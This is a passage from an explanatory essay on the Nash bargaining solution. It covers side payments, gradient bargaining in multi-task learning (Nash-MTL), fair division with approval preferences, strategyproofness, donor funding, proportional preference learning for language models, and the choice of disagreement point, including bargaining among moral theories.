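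Now suppose agent 1 can pay any amount, but only a fraction k of each unit benefits agent 2. The rest might be lost because agent 2 has little use for money or because arranging the payment is expensive. If agent 1 takes its action and pays 5, the gains are 5 and 5k. Agent 2 does better than under the lottery whenever k is above 4/10, so compensation is worthwhile here even if half of it is lost. But if the second action were worth 9 instead of 4, k would have to exceed 9/10. Compensation is therefore least useful when the two actions are almost equally valuable, since the agents then gain little from always taking the better one.

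If payment isn't enforceable, agent 2 has to expect that agent 1 will take the first action and keep the proceeds. Agent 2 would then be better off insisting on the lottery, provided it can trust the draw.

Garrabrant gives the example of a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. A critic suggested that they pick one city and that whoever prefers it compensate the other. Garrabrant agreed that people who can transfer utility at a fixed exchange rate should maximise the sum of their utilities and then pay compensation. But he had deliberately picked a decision so big that efficient compensation might not exist. His reply works well for the couple, who probably share their money already, but less well for companies, which can put a price on most of what they disagree about.

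The Coase theorem holds that parties who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. Political scientists have used it since the 1980s to explain why countries create international institutions, which reduce the costs of bargaining. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay argue in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* that low bargaining costs aren't enough. In their model, cooperation without side payments is inefficient in all but special cases.

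Agents without money could trade influence over later decisions instead. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* connects this with work by Andrew Critch on a machine that acts for several people with different beliefs. The machine maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, and each person's weight grows or shrinks with the accuracy of his predictions. Suppose two people start with equal weights, and one thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain while the other thinks 40 per cent. If it rains, their weights become 2/3 and 1/3. If it stays dry, they become 1/4 and 3/4. The two people have in effect bet their bargaining power on the weather. Each expects to gain by his own estimate, so the arrangement appeals to both beforehand.

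### Dividing a step between tasks

Machine learning researchers have applied Nash's rule to a less familiar kind of division in multi-task learning, where they train one neural network to do several tasks, such as labelling the objects in a picture and estimating how far away they are. Each task has a gradient, which here means the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters would reduce that task's errors fastest, together with the steepness of that reduction. (The usual mathematical definition has the opposite sign.) The researchers change the parameters by a small step, recalculate the gradients, and repeat this many thousands of times.

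Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat each step as a bargaining problem, with the tasks as the agents. The feasible set contains every step Δ up to a fixed length, and the disagreement point is to leave the network as it is. Task i's gain is g_i · Δ, which measures how far the step moves along its gradient g_i. The method, called Nash-MTL, looks for the step with the largest product of gains. This step has the form

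Δ = Σ a_i g_i, with a_i = 1/(g_i · Δ),

up to its overall length. A task that benefits little from the step therefore receives a larger coefficient a_i.

If the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), a step along one of them makes no difference to the other tasks. Nash-MTL then rescales every gradient to length 1 and adds them up, so all the tasks advance at once. With ten tasks, each makes 1/√10, or 32 per cent, of the progress it would make if the whole step followed its own gradient, the same figure as for dividing a budget with α = 1/2. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of the ten parts sum to the squared length of the step, so the method in effect divides the squared length among the tasks, and each task's progress is the square root of its share. Picking one task at random for every step would give each an average of only 10 per cent. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric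 Bargaining Game* (2023) extends the method to unequal weights, and task i's progress with orthogonal gradients is then √w_i.

With two tasks, the best step always points halfway between their gradients. If the angle between the gradients is 120 degrees, each task makes half the progress it could make alone, while alternating between the tasks at random would give each an average of a quarter. If the gradients point in opposite directions, no step helps both tasks and the bargaining stops.

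In 2022, Nash-MTL did better than the established methods on several benchmarks. Navon and colleagues trained one network to predict 11 properties of molecules and compared its errors with those of 11 separate networks. On average, the errors were 178 per cent worse with the sum of the tasks' losses, 62 per cent worse with Nash-MTL and 78 per cent worse with a much simpler method that adds the logarithms of the losses. Most of the improvement over plain addition therefore seems to have come from removing the effect of the losses' units, which doesn't require bargaining over gradients. In another experiment, a simulated robot learned ten tasks, such as opening a window. It succeeded 91 per cent of the time with Nash-MTL, 90 per cent with a separate controller for each task and 49 per cent with an ordinary shared controller.

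The main drawback is the time needed to calculate every task's gradient at every step. In the robot experiment, training took more than five times as long as with the ordinary shared controller. Recalculating the coefficients once every 100 steps removed almost all of the delay but lowered the success rate to 87 per cent.

Researchers have since used the method in other systems. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) uses it to combine parts of a network that specialise in different inputs. *Win-Win Fusion* (2026) describes a system that merges images from different sensors and divides the result into labelled regions. The system uses Nash-MTL only when the angle between the two tasks' gradients is at most 90 degrees. At larger angles, it picks one task at random and removes the part of its gradient that works against the other task.

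*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) explains that methods of this kind converge if every step is a weighted average of the gradients and doesn't work against any task. The network then approaches a point where some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so no small step would help every task. Reaching such a point doesn't guarantee that the tasks have made similar progress. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) finds that orthogonal gradients alone don't necessarily correct an imbalance between tasks, and suggests that aligning the combined step equally well with each task matters more.

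In a newer test, described in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained language models to solve mathematical problems accurately, briefly and clearly, using nine ways of combining the three objectives. Under Nash-MTL, the answers of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, became shorter and clearer, but their accuracy fell from its earlier peak. Most of the other methods had the same problem. On a similar model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nash-MTL improved all three objectives. The bargain guarantees progress on every objective only for a sufficiently small step along exact gradients. Training estimates the gradients from samples and takes hundreds of larger steps, so an objective can get worse over the whole run even though every step was meant to improve it.

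## What changes when some agents' interests overlap?

If every agent wants something different, the probability placed on any one option can benefit only one of them. In most groups, though, some interests overlap. Several members of a club may be free on the same evening, and several taxpayers may be happy to fund the same charity. Probability placed on a shared option can then benefit several agents at once, and the rule for combining their utilities determines who gains from the overlap.

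In the model of Aziz and colleagues, each agent either likes or dislikes each outcome. This isolates the effect of overlap, because agents differ in what they like but not in how strongly they like it. An agent's utility is the total share of the outcomes it likes. These shares can be probabilities in a lottery, time in a schedule or money in a budget. If a television station gives half its airtime to news and a fifth to sport, a viewer who likes only these two has a utility of 0.7. The model can't represent outcomes that are worth more together than apart, but it needs little information from people, who only have to tick the outcomes they like.

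### One example under four rules

Suppose three agents have equal weights. Agent 1 likes a and b, agent 2 likes only b, and agent 3 likes only c. If we also write a, b and c for the shares of the three outcomes, the product of the agents' utilities is

(a + b) × b × c.

Moving share from a to b doesn't affect agent 1 and helps agent 2, so the Nash solution has a = 0. The product is then b²c, which is largest at b = 2/3 and c = 1/3.

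The egalitarian rule maximises the smallest utility, and if several mixtures tie, it maximises the second smallest, and so on. Here it gives b and c half each. Maximising the sum of the utilities gives b everything, because each unit of b counts twice. Random dictatorship lets each agent control a third of the mixture, but agent 1 has two favourites. If it splits its third evenly between them, a gets 1/6, b gets 1/2 and c gets 1/3.

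| Rule | Shares of a, b, c | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Agent 3's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Egalitarian | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Largest sum | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Random dictatorship wastes the sixth that goes to a, since moving it to b would help agent 2 and harm nobody. The other three rules are efficient. (Every agent's best possible utility is 1 in this model, so maximising the sum is the same as relative utilitarianism.)

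The efficient rules differ in who benefits from the overlap. If agent 1 liked only a, the interests of all three agents would conflict completely, and both the Nash and the egalitarian rule would give each agent a third. If agent 1 comes to like b as well, the Nash rule gives the whole benefit to agents 1 and 2, and agent 3 still gets a third. Under the egalitarian rule, agent 3 rises from a third to a half because agents 1 and 2 now both like b. If the group maximises the sum, agent 3 gets nothing.

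Aziz and colleagues prove a general version of this for groups that split into camps, where nobody likes another camp's outcomes. Let λ_k be the share that goes to camp k, which has n_k of the n members. Each member's utility is λ_k times what it would be if the camp decided alone, so the Nash product contains the factor

Π λ_k^{n_k}.

This is largest when λ_k = n_k/n, by the same calculation as for single-objective actions. Each camp therefore gets a share proportional to its size and divides it as if the other camps didn't exist. How well a camp's members agree with each other doesn't affect anyone outside it. The egalitarian rule lacks this property, though someone who thinks the worst-off should benefit from other people's luck may not see this as a fault. Aziz and colleagues think the egalitarian rule suits a club that must offer each member some important training.

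When the overlaps don't divide the agents into separate camps, the Nash shares can be irrational numbers. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four agents, who like {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {c}. The solution gives c about 64 per cent and a and b about 18 per cent each, and the exact shares involve √17.

### What a group is sure to get

Under the Nash rule each agent is sure of at least 1/n of its best gain. With overlapping interests, we can ask for similar guarantees for groups. Aziz and colleagues define several, each for a group of s agents out of n:

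- Unanimous fair share: if the s agents like exactly the same outcomes, each of them has a utility of at least s/n.
- Average fair share: if there is at least one outcome that all s agents like, their average utility is at least s/n.
- Core fair share: the s agents can't find a mixture that they would rather impose with probability s/n, even if they got nothing the rest of the time. "Rather" means that some of them would gain and none would lose.

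The Nash rule satisfies all of these conditions, but the egalitarian rule fails even the first. If 99 agents like b and one likes c, the egalitarian rule gives each outcome probability 1/2.

The proof for the core uses the optimality condition for the Nash solution. With equal weights, it says that for every mixture q,

Σ u_i(q)/U_i ≤ n,

where U_i is agent i's utility under the Nash solution and u_i(q) is its utility under q. Suppose a group of s agents would rather impose q with probability s/n. Then (s/n) × u_i(q) is at least U_i for every member, and larger than U_i for at least one. Dividing by U_i and by s/n, we get

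u_i(q)/U_i ≥ n/s,

again with a strict inequality for at least one member. Adding this up over the s members gives a total above s × n/s = n. The agents outside the group can only add to this total, because their utilities are never negative. The sum over all agents therefore exceeds n, which contradicts the optimality condition, so no such group exists.

This proof works for any nonnegative utilities, not just when agents either like or dislike each outcome. It also works for unequal weights if we replace s/n with the group's total weight. If the group includes every agent, the guarantee is just that the solution is efficient.

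Average fair share follows from the same condition. If all s members of a group like outcome a, and q chooses a with certainty, then u_i(q) = 1 for each member. The sum of 1/U_i over the group is therefore at most n, and the average of 1/U_i is at most n/s. The average of positive numbers is at least the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals, so the group's average utility is at least s/n.

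Neither the average guarantee nor the core implies the other. Suppose four agents like {a}, {a, b}, {b} and {c} respectively, and a, b and c have shares of 35, 35 and 30 per cent. The two agents who like a have utilities of 0.35 and 0.70. Their average is 0.525, above the required 1/2, and the other groups also meet the guarantee. But the shares are not in the core, because the first three agents could impose an even split between a and b with probability 3/4. This would raise their utilities to 0.375, 0.75 and 0.375. The Nash solution gives them these same utilities and gives the fourth agent 0.25.

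Sometimes the average guarantee leaves only one possible mixture. Suppose a five-member club must decide how often to meet on each of four evenings.

| Member | Free evenings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, Tuesday |
| 2 | Monday, Wednesday |
| 3 | Tuesday, Thursday |
| 4 | Wednesday, Thursday |
| 5 | Thursday |

Let m, t, w and h be the shares of Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Members 1 and 2 are both free on Monday, so their utilities must sum to at least 2 × 2/5. Members 3, 4 and 5 are all free on Thursday, so theirs must sum to at least 3 × 3/5:

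2m + t + w ≥ 4/5 and t + w + 3h ≥ 9/5.

Adding these gives 2(m + t + w) + 3h ≥ 13/5. Since the shares sum to 1, the left-hand side is 2 + h, so h is at least 3/5. The first inequality then requires m to be at least 2/5, which leaves nothing for Tuesday and Wednesday. The only schedule that meets the guarantee is the Nash solution, which puts two-fifths of the meetings on Monday and three-fifths on Thursday.

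Brandl and colleagues report a 2002 result by Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong that, among rules that maximise Σ f(U_i) for some increasing, smooth function f, only the Nash rule guarantees unanimous fair share. Suppose each camp likes a single outcome of its own. The guarantee then forces a camp with a fraction x of the agents to get a share of exactly x. If this is the maximum, moving a little share from one camp to another must leave the sum unchanged to first order, so x f′(x) has to be the same for every camp. As this must hold for camps of any size, f′(x) is proportional to 1/x, and f is a logarithm plus a constant. Someone who wants to add up some function of the utilities can therefore reach the product without Nash's axioms. The result doesn't cover other kinds of rules.

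### The temptation to misreport

A rule is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting what it likes, whatever the others report. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved in 2005 that no rule for this model is efficient, strategyproof and fair enough to give every agent at least 1/n. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* quotes a stronger theorem from 2021, whose fairness condition requires only that nobody gets zero. Weakening the fairness condition therefore doesn't help unless the rule may give some agents zero. Maximising the sum of utilities is efficient and strategyproof, but it can give some agents zero.

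The Nash rule is efficient and fair, so some agent must be able to gain by lying. In the first example no lie helps agent 1. If it claims to like only a, the Nash rule gives each outcome a third, and agent 1 gets 2/3 from a and b, the same as before. (Under the egalitarian rule the same lie raises its utility from 1/2 to 2/3.) But a profitable lie is possible with four agents:

| Agent | Likes |
|---|---|
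| 1 | a, d |
| 2 | a, c |
| 3 | b, c, d |
| 4 | b |

If every agent is honest, the Nash rule gives a and b a probability of 1/2 each, and every agent has a utility of 1/2. Agents 3 and 4 each control a quarter of the probability and put it on b. If agent 3 instead claims not to like b, the rule gives all four outcomes a probability of 1/4. Agent 3 actually likes three of them, so its utility rises to 3/4, while agent 4's falls to 1/4. Agent 3 no longer contributes its quarter to b but still benefits from the quarter that agent 4 puts there.

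In larger groups with the same pattern, an agent can almost double its utility by lying. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* proves that no lie can fully double it. Let p be the mixture if agent i is honest and q the mixture if it lies. By the optimality condition, the ratios u_j(q)/u_j(p) sum to at most n. If the lie doubled agent i's utility, the other n − 1 ratios would sum to at most n − 2. Their average would be at most 1 − 1/(n − 1), so their product would be less than 1/e, or about 0.37. But the paper also shows that one agent's report can't reduce the product of the others' utilities by that much.

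The limit holds for any concave utilities, and a group that lies together also can't more than double every member's utility. Adjusting the rule slightly wouldn't lower the limit, because every rule with average fair share allows some agent to come arbitrarily close to doubling its utility by lying, as does every rule that maximises a sum of strictly concave functions of the utilities. Under the egalitarian rule, the largest possible gain from lying grows in proportion to the number of outcomes.

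The paper also simulates groups of up to 100 voters choosing between ten outcomes, with preferences generated in three ways. With 100 voters, somebody could gain by lying under the Nash rule in almost every case. The most successful liar gained 11 to 18 per cent on average, compared with 73 or 74 per cent under the egalitarian rule. The simulated liars know everyone else's report, so real voters would probably gain less.

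A group can sometimes discourage lying by excluding people from outcomes they claim to dislike, as when a club turns members away from meetings they said they couldn't attend. In the example with four agents, agent 3 would gain nothing by lying, because it would lose access to b. Aziz and colleagues show that exclusion removes every profitable lie under the egalitarian rule but not under the Nash rule, where an agent can also gain by claiming to like outcomes it doesn't. In a counterexample with 36 agents, one who likes only a claims to like b as well, and the share of a rises from 41.64 to 41.80 per cent, which is probably too small a gain to motivate a lie in practice.

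Whether fairness conflicts with honest reporting also depends on the kind of preferences agents have. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) gives Leontief preferences, under which an agent wants projects funded in fixed proportions, as a case where a strategyproof rule can satisfy the core guarantee.

### A strategyproof alternative

If honesty matters more than efficiency, a group can use the conditional utilitarian rule, a variant of random dictatorship. Each agent controls a share of 1/n, which goes to the most popular of the outcomes it likes. Tied outcomes split the share equally. In the first example, agent 1's third now goes to b, because two agents like b and only one likes a. This avoids the waste of random dictatorship and gives the same result as the Nash rule.

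An agent's own share always goes to an outcome it likes, so its report matters to it only by changing where the other agents' shares go. Hiding that it likes an outcome may move their shares away from that outcome, and pretending to like one may move their shares towards it. Aziz and colleagues prove that neither kind of misreport can benefit the agent.

| Rule | Efficient | Strategyproof | At least 1/n for each agent | Unanimous fair share | Average and core fair share |
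|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Egalitarian | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nash | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The conditional utilitarian rule can be inefficient, as it is in the club example. Three members are free on Thursday and two on each other evening, so members 3, 4 and 5 choose Thursday. Member 1 splits equally between Monday and Tuesday, which tie, and member 2 does the same between Monday and Wednesday. The result is 20 per cent Monday, 10 per cent each for Tuesday and Wednesday, and 60 per cent Thursday. If the club moved the Tuesday meetings to Monday and the Wednesday meetings to Thursday, member 5 could attend 70 per cent of meetings instead of 60. The other four members could attend as many meetings as before, because each would lose 10 per cent on one evening and gain 10 per cent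 on another.

This problem can't arise with fewer than five agents or fewer than four outcomes. It also can't arise if the outcomes can be ordered so that the ones each agent likes are all next to each other, as when the outcomes are evenings and each member is free for a single run of consecutive evenings.

To see how much total utility the rule usually loses, Aziz and colleagues randomly generated which outcomes each agent liked, for groups of 3 to 20 agents with 3 to 20 outcomes. They drew 100 cases for each combination of sizes and compared the sum of utilities under the rule with the largest possible sum.

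| Rule | Average share of the largest sum, by group size | Lowest share in any case |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 91 to 99.5% | 73% |
| Nash | 88 to 98% | 70% |
| Egalitarian | 75 to 93% | 36% |

If a mixture reaches 95 per cent of the largest sum, no other mixture can raise everybody's utility by more than about 5 per cent. So the conditional utilitarian rule was close to efficient in these tests. Its average sum was higher than that of the Nash rule, which is efficient but gives up some total utility to protect minorities.

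The theoretical guarantee gets weaker as the group grows. With 8 agents, no other mixture can multiply everybody's utility by more than 1.14, but with 1,000 agents the bound is 3.7. The simulations include at most 20 agents, so the case for this rule is much stronger for small groups than for very large ones.

### Paying for public projects

Agents who contribute their own money can also decide whether to take part. If donors pool their money and their contributions serve as weights, the Nash rule spends each contribution only on projects that its donor accepts. Brandl and colleagues prove in their main theorem that if a donor gives an extra euro, spending on the projects she accepts rises by at least a euro.

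When donors' interests overlap, a new contribution can raise spending on a project by more than the amount contributed. Suppose one donor accepts projects b and c, another accepts only c, and each gives 100 euros. The rule spends all 200 on c. A third donor, who accepts only b, then adds 100. The product is now largest when b and c get 150 each. The third donor's 100 euros have raised spending on b by 150, because half of the first donor's money now goes to b. Spending on c falls by 50 euros, which is a loss for the second donor, although c still gets more than the 100 he gave.

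Simpler methods lack one of these properties. Splitting each contribution equally among the projects its donor accepts is inefficient. Maximising the sum can spend people's money on projects they reject, which gives them a reason to stay out. The conditional utilitarian rule rewards contributions but is inefficient. Brandl and colleagues know of no other rule that is efficient and rewards contributions in this way for any number of projects, but they haven't proved that none exists.

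Other researchers showed in 2016 that the Nash rule also corresponds to a market outcome called a Lindahl equilibrium. Suppose that donor i, who contributes C_i, faces a personal price of C_i u_i(x)/U_i for each euro that goes to project x. For each funded project, the donors' prices add up to exactly one euro. At these prices, the chosen distribution costs each donor exactly her contribution, and no other distribution she could afford would give her more utility.

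The guarantee for contributors is weaker if donors like some accepted projects more than others. In an example from Brandl and colleagues, one donor values only a, while the other values a euro for b three times as much as a euro for a. If each gives 100 euros, the rule spends 150 on a and 50 on b, which is worth 150 + 3 × 50 = 300 to the second donor. If she stayed out and gave her 100 euros to b, the outcome would be worth 100 + 3 × 100 = 400 to her. The theorem still holds, because it counts all spending on projects she accepts, but she has a good reason to leave. Brandl and colleagues prove that no efficient rule can offer the stronger guarantee, which values her contribution as if it all went to her favourite project. The case for their rule is therefore strongest when donors are nearly indifferent between the projects they accept, or get something extra for taking part, such as matching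 funds from an employer.

### Representing groups in a language model

Developers of language models also have to combine conflicting preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained to favour the kind they prefer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent another, a model that maximises the learned reward will always give the first. They want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first, as under random dictatorship.

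Pairwise comparisons don't determine these shares, however. Suppose half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie, and A and C are each the favourite of half the people. If the two rankings are instead B, A, C and C, A, B, every comparison is still a tie, but the favourites are B and C.

The comparisons do give an upper limit on the share of people who rank an answer first. Those people prefer it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the answer's lowest score against any rival. Kim, Zhang and colleagues make each answer's probability proportional to this limit. With two answers, each answer's probability equals the share of people who prefer it. In the example with ties, each answer has a limit of 1/2 and gets a probability of 1/3.

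They used the method to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and compared the results with those of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from the same kind of comparisons. The win rate in the table is how often evaluators would prefer the trained model's answer to the original model's. The representation score is the lowest ratio of any answer's probability to its supporters' share of the population, so 1 would mean perfect proportionality.

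| Test | Win rate, proportional method | Win rate, DPO | Representation, proportional method | Representation, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style of answer | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The results are modest. In the colour test, the worst-represented group still got only 9 per cent of its proportional share, and the win rate fell a lot. In the expertise test, the methods barely differed. The evaluators were simulated, and in the last two tests another language model classified the answers, which added noise. The researchers call the findings initial evidence.

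Their aim also differs from the Nash rule's because it depends only on people's first choices. If half the people rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, then B is a compromise that nobody ranks first. The method gives B a third of the probability, but only because the comparisons are also consistent with half the people liking B best.

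## How much depends on the zero point and on how the agents are counted?

Besides the agents' preferences, the Nash product depends on a zero point for each agent and a list of the agents with their weights. So far, an agent's zero has usually been what it gets when the group takes someone else's action. Other zeros can change the result from an even lottery to a single action chosen with certainty.

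### Moving the zero

Suppose again that each agent has its own single-objective action. If we measure utilities as fractions of each agent's maximum, agent i gets 1 from its own action, 0 from any other, and p_i on average. Now let agent i's disagreement utility be d_i, and suppose that these utilities sum to less than 1. The Nash product is

Π (p_i − d_i)^{w_i}.

The gains p_i − d_i always sum to 1 − Σ d_j, so the agents are dividing a fixed total, as they did when every zero was 0. The best division again gives each agent a share w_i of the total:

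p_i = d_i + w_i(1 − Σ d_j).

Each agent gets what it would have had without an agreement, and the agents divide the rest in proportion to their weights. If two agents have equal weights and disagreement utilities of 0.4 and 0, the lottery is 70:30. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with disagreement utilities of 0 would give the same lottery, so the lottery alone doesn't show whether an agent has a better fallback or more weight. If the disagreement utilities sum to more than 1, no lottery is acceptable to everyone.

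Units still make no difference. Doubling an agent's numbers doubles its disagreement utility and its maximum, so the fraction d_i stays the same.

An agent can also be above its zero when the group ignores it. Suppose two agents have equal weights, and the first gains v from its own action and nothing otherwise. The second gains 2 from its own action, but it already gains 1 when the group takes the first agent's. If the first agent's action has probability p, the product is

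pv × (p + 2(1 − p)) = v × p(2 − p).

The product of the gains rises until p = 1, so the second agent never gets its action. Going from p = 0.9 to p = 1 raises the first agent's gain by 11 per cent and lowers the second's, from 1.1 to 1, by only 9 per cent. The formula gives the same answer. The second agent's zero point is one unit below its utility when it is ignored, so d_2 = −1 and p_2 = −1 + ½ × 2 = 0.

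In a larger group, an agent can be excluded even if it gains much less when ignored. With ten equally weighted agents, nine of whom get nothing when ignored, the tenth is excluded once its gain when ignored reaches a ninth of the extra gain from its own action. The same effect explains why bananas rose to 10.9 per cent when every losing agent kept 0.01 of a unit, since that amount is much larger relative to one pearl than to 1,000 bananas.

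Before multiplying, the rule must still exclude mixtures that leave anyone below zero, because two losses have a positive product. With unequal weights, the product may not be a real number, since a negative number raised to the power 0.3 isn't one.

The exclusion has to apply to expected gains, though, not to single actions. In the 70:30 lottery, the first agent falls below its zero of 0.4 whenever the second agent's action is drawn. If the rule excluded every action that could do this, only the first agent's action would remain.

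### What happens without an agreement?

For people, the zero point is often a matter of fact. If Ann and Bob don't agree, each spends Saturday alone. Suppose Ann finds a ticket for one person to something else, which makes a Saturday without Bob worth 3 to her instead of 0. With their original numbers, the probability of the concert rises from 54 to 72.5 per cent. Ann's expected value is then 6.8 and Bob's is 2.4, even though she never uses the ticket.

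It may be harder to say what happens without an agreement if the agents affect each other. The zero point could be what each agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do, or the result of an equilibrium in which each responds as well as possible to the others, but there may be several equilibria. With three or more agents, two might cooperate without the third, so "no agreement" no longer describes a single outcome.

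In 1953 Nash extended his theory to threats. Each of two players first chooses what to do if the talks fail, and the players then receive the Nash solution calculated from those choices. For two equally weighted agents in complete conflict, the formula becomes

p_1 = 1/2 + (d_1 − d_2)/2.

The outcome depends only on the difference between the disagreement utilities, so agent 1 benefits from threatening an action that would hurt both agents, provided it would hurt agent 2 more. If both would get 0.2 by acting alone, they toss a fair coin. If agent 1 can threaten an action that would lower its own utility by 0.1 and agent 2's by 0.3, the disagreement utilities become 0.1 and −0.1, and agent 1's probability of winning the toss rises to 60 per cent.

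Agent 2 may have threats of its own. Nash showed that with two players there is exactly one pair of disagreement utilities at which neither can improve its bargain by changing its threat. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies cooperation between agents too far apart to interact, notes that his proof needs a separate set of strategies for disagreement and so doesn't directly apply to that setting.

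Threats are also hard to enforce, because once the talks have failed, agent 1 would rather not lose the 0.1. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find this much less of a problem when the players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. Even enforceable threats are a poor basis for a fair division, since they reward the ability to do harm. Threats also make little sense between one person's goals.

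Random dictatorship is another candidate for the zero point. Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, considers two players with no fixed disagreement point. If they can't agree, a fair draw selects one of them to choose the bargain, within certain limits. Under random dictatorship, when every agent wants something different, each agent's disagreement utility is its weight. The weights sum to 1, so there is nothing left to bargain over, and the formula gives p_i = w_i. This is the same lottery as with disagreement utilities of 0, but it is now the default and the only mixture acceptable to every agent.

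If there is a compromise, random dictatorship leaves the agents something to gain, but using it as the zero point can count the weights twice. In the earlier example, two agents have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, each gets 1 from its own action, and both get 0.6 from the compromise. With zeros at 0, they expect 0.90 and 0.15. With random dictatorship as the zero point, they expect 0.93 and 0.105, because agent 1's weight both improves its fallback and increases its share of the gains from agreeing. If the weights affect only the fallback, and the agents' gains have equal exponents, they expect 0.917 and 0.125.

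### Bargaining among moral theories

The choice of zero is hardest when the agents are not people and nothing would actually happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, study a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as the bargainers and the person's credences (degrees of belief) in them as the weights. A theory's utility function, which they call its choiceworthiness function, ranks actions by how strongly the theory favours them.

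The best-known alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which averages the theories' numbers, weighted by credence. Unlike the Nash product, this requires an exchange rate between theories, such as how much a broken promise in one counts against a lost life in another. Another alternative, "my favourite theory", is to follow the theory with the highest credence and ignore the rest.

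Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three kinds of zero point: the lowest utility available to each theory, random dictatorship, and something outside the bargain, such as doing nothing. When two theories disagree about two options, using the lowest available utility gives each theory's favourite a probability equal to our credence in that theory, as in the case with zero disagreement values.

A drawback of using the lowest available utility as the zero point is that an option nobody would choose can affect the result. In one example, Abdullah must award a grant and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

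| Application | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating an infectious disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose his credence is evenly divided. Among the first three applications, the lowest utilities are 10 and 0, so eradication has the largest product, 5 × 9 = 45. If the migraine application counts too, the all-species theory's zero falls to −50, and cash transfers win with 60 × 10 = 600 against 65 × 9 = 585. Adding an application that the all-species theory ranks far below the rest has moved the grant to an option that theory ranks lower than eradication, because every other option now counts as a large gain for the theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this kind of effect as a reason to take the lowest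 utilities among Pareto-efficient options only. They add that versions of MEC that use the spread of each theory's utilities to put theories on a common scale have a similar problem and a similar remedy.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a different zero point, inspired by markets. Each theory gets a share of the person's money equal to her credence in it. If the theories can't agree, each share goes to the cause its theory recommends. Someone who is 60 per cent confident in a theory that favours deworming, and 40 per cent in one that favours soup kitchens, would divide her donations 60:40 unless another division was better according to both theories.

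They illustrate such an improvement with Jane, who is torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people harms them. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. If all her money goes to one cause, fertility treatment is worth 10 on the first theory and −10 on the second, contraception is worth the reverse, and nets are worth 3 on both. If she has equal credence in the theories and spends half the money on each one's preferred cause, the gains and losses cancel out, so funding nets is better on both theories.

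With equal credences, any of the zeros discussed here gives this answer. But suppose that Jane has 80 per cent credence in total utilitarianism. The answers then vary widely:

| Zero point | Utilities at zero | Exponents | Fertility treatment | Nets | Resulting utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 10% | 90% | 3.7, 1.7 |
| Lowest among efficient options | −10, −10 | 0.8, 0.2 | 43% | 57% | 6.0, −2.6 |
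| Random dictatorship | 6, −6 | 0.8, 0.2 | 64% | 36% | 7.5, −5.3 |
| Each theory spends its share | 6, −6 | Equal | 56% | 44% | 6.9, −4.3 |

The last two rows start from the same utilities, but Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal exponents, so the credences affect only the fallback. Doing nothing is the best zero point for anti-natalism because it rules out any result that theory ranks below an empty budget.

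#### Can an unlikely theory take over?

A common objection to MEC is that it is fanatical, because a theory with a tiny credence can determine the choice by assigning enormous values. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, so even a slight chance that they suffer could lead her to devote nearly all her time and money to them.

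The Nash product avoids the most direct form of this problem, since multiplying a theory's utilities by a trillion changes nothing. But a bad zero can still let an unlikely theory win. Suppose that theory 1 has 99 per cent credence, theory 2 has 1 per cent, and each favours a different option. If theory 2's zero is the option it dislikes, the formula with non-zero disagreement utilities gives

p_1 = d_1 + 0.99(1 − d_1),

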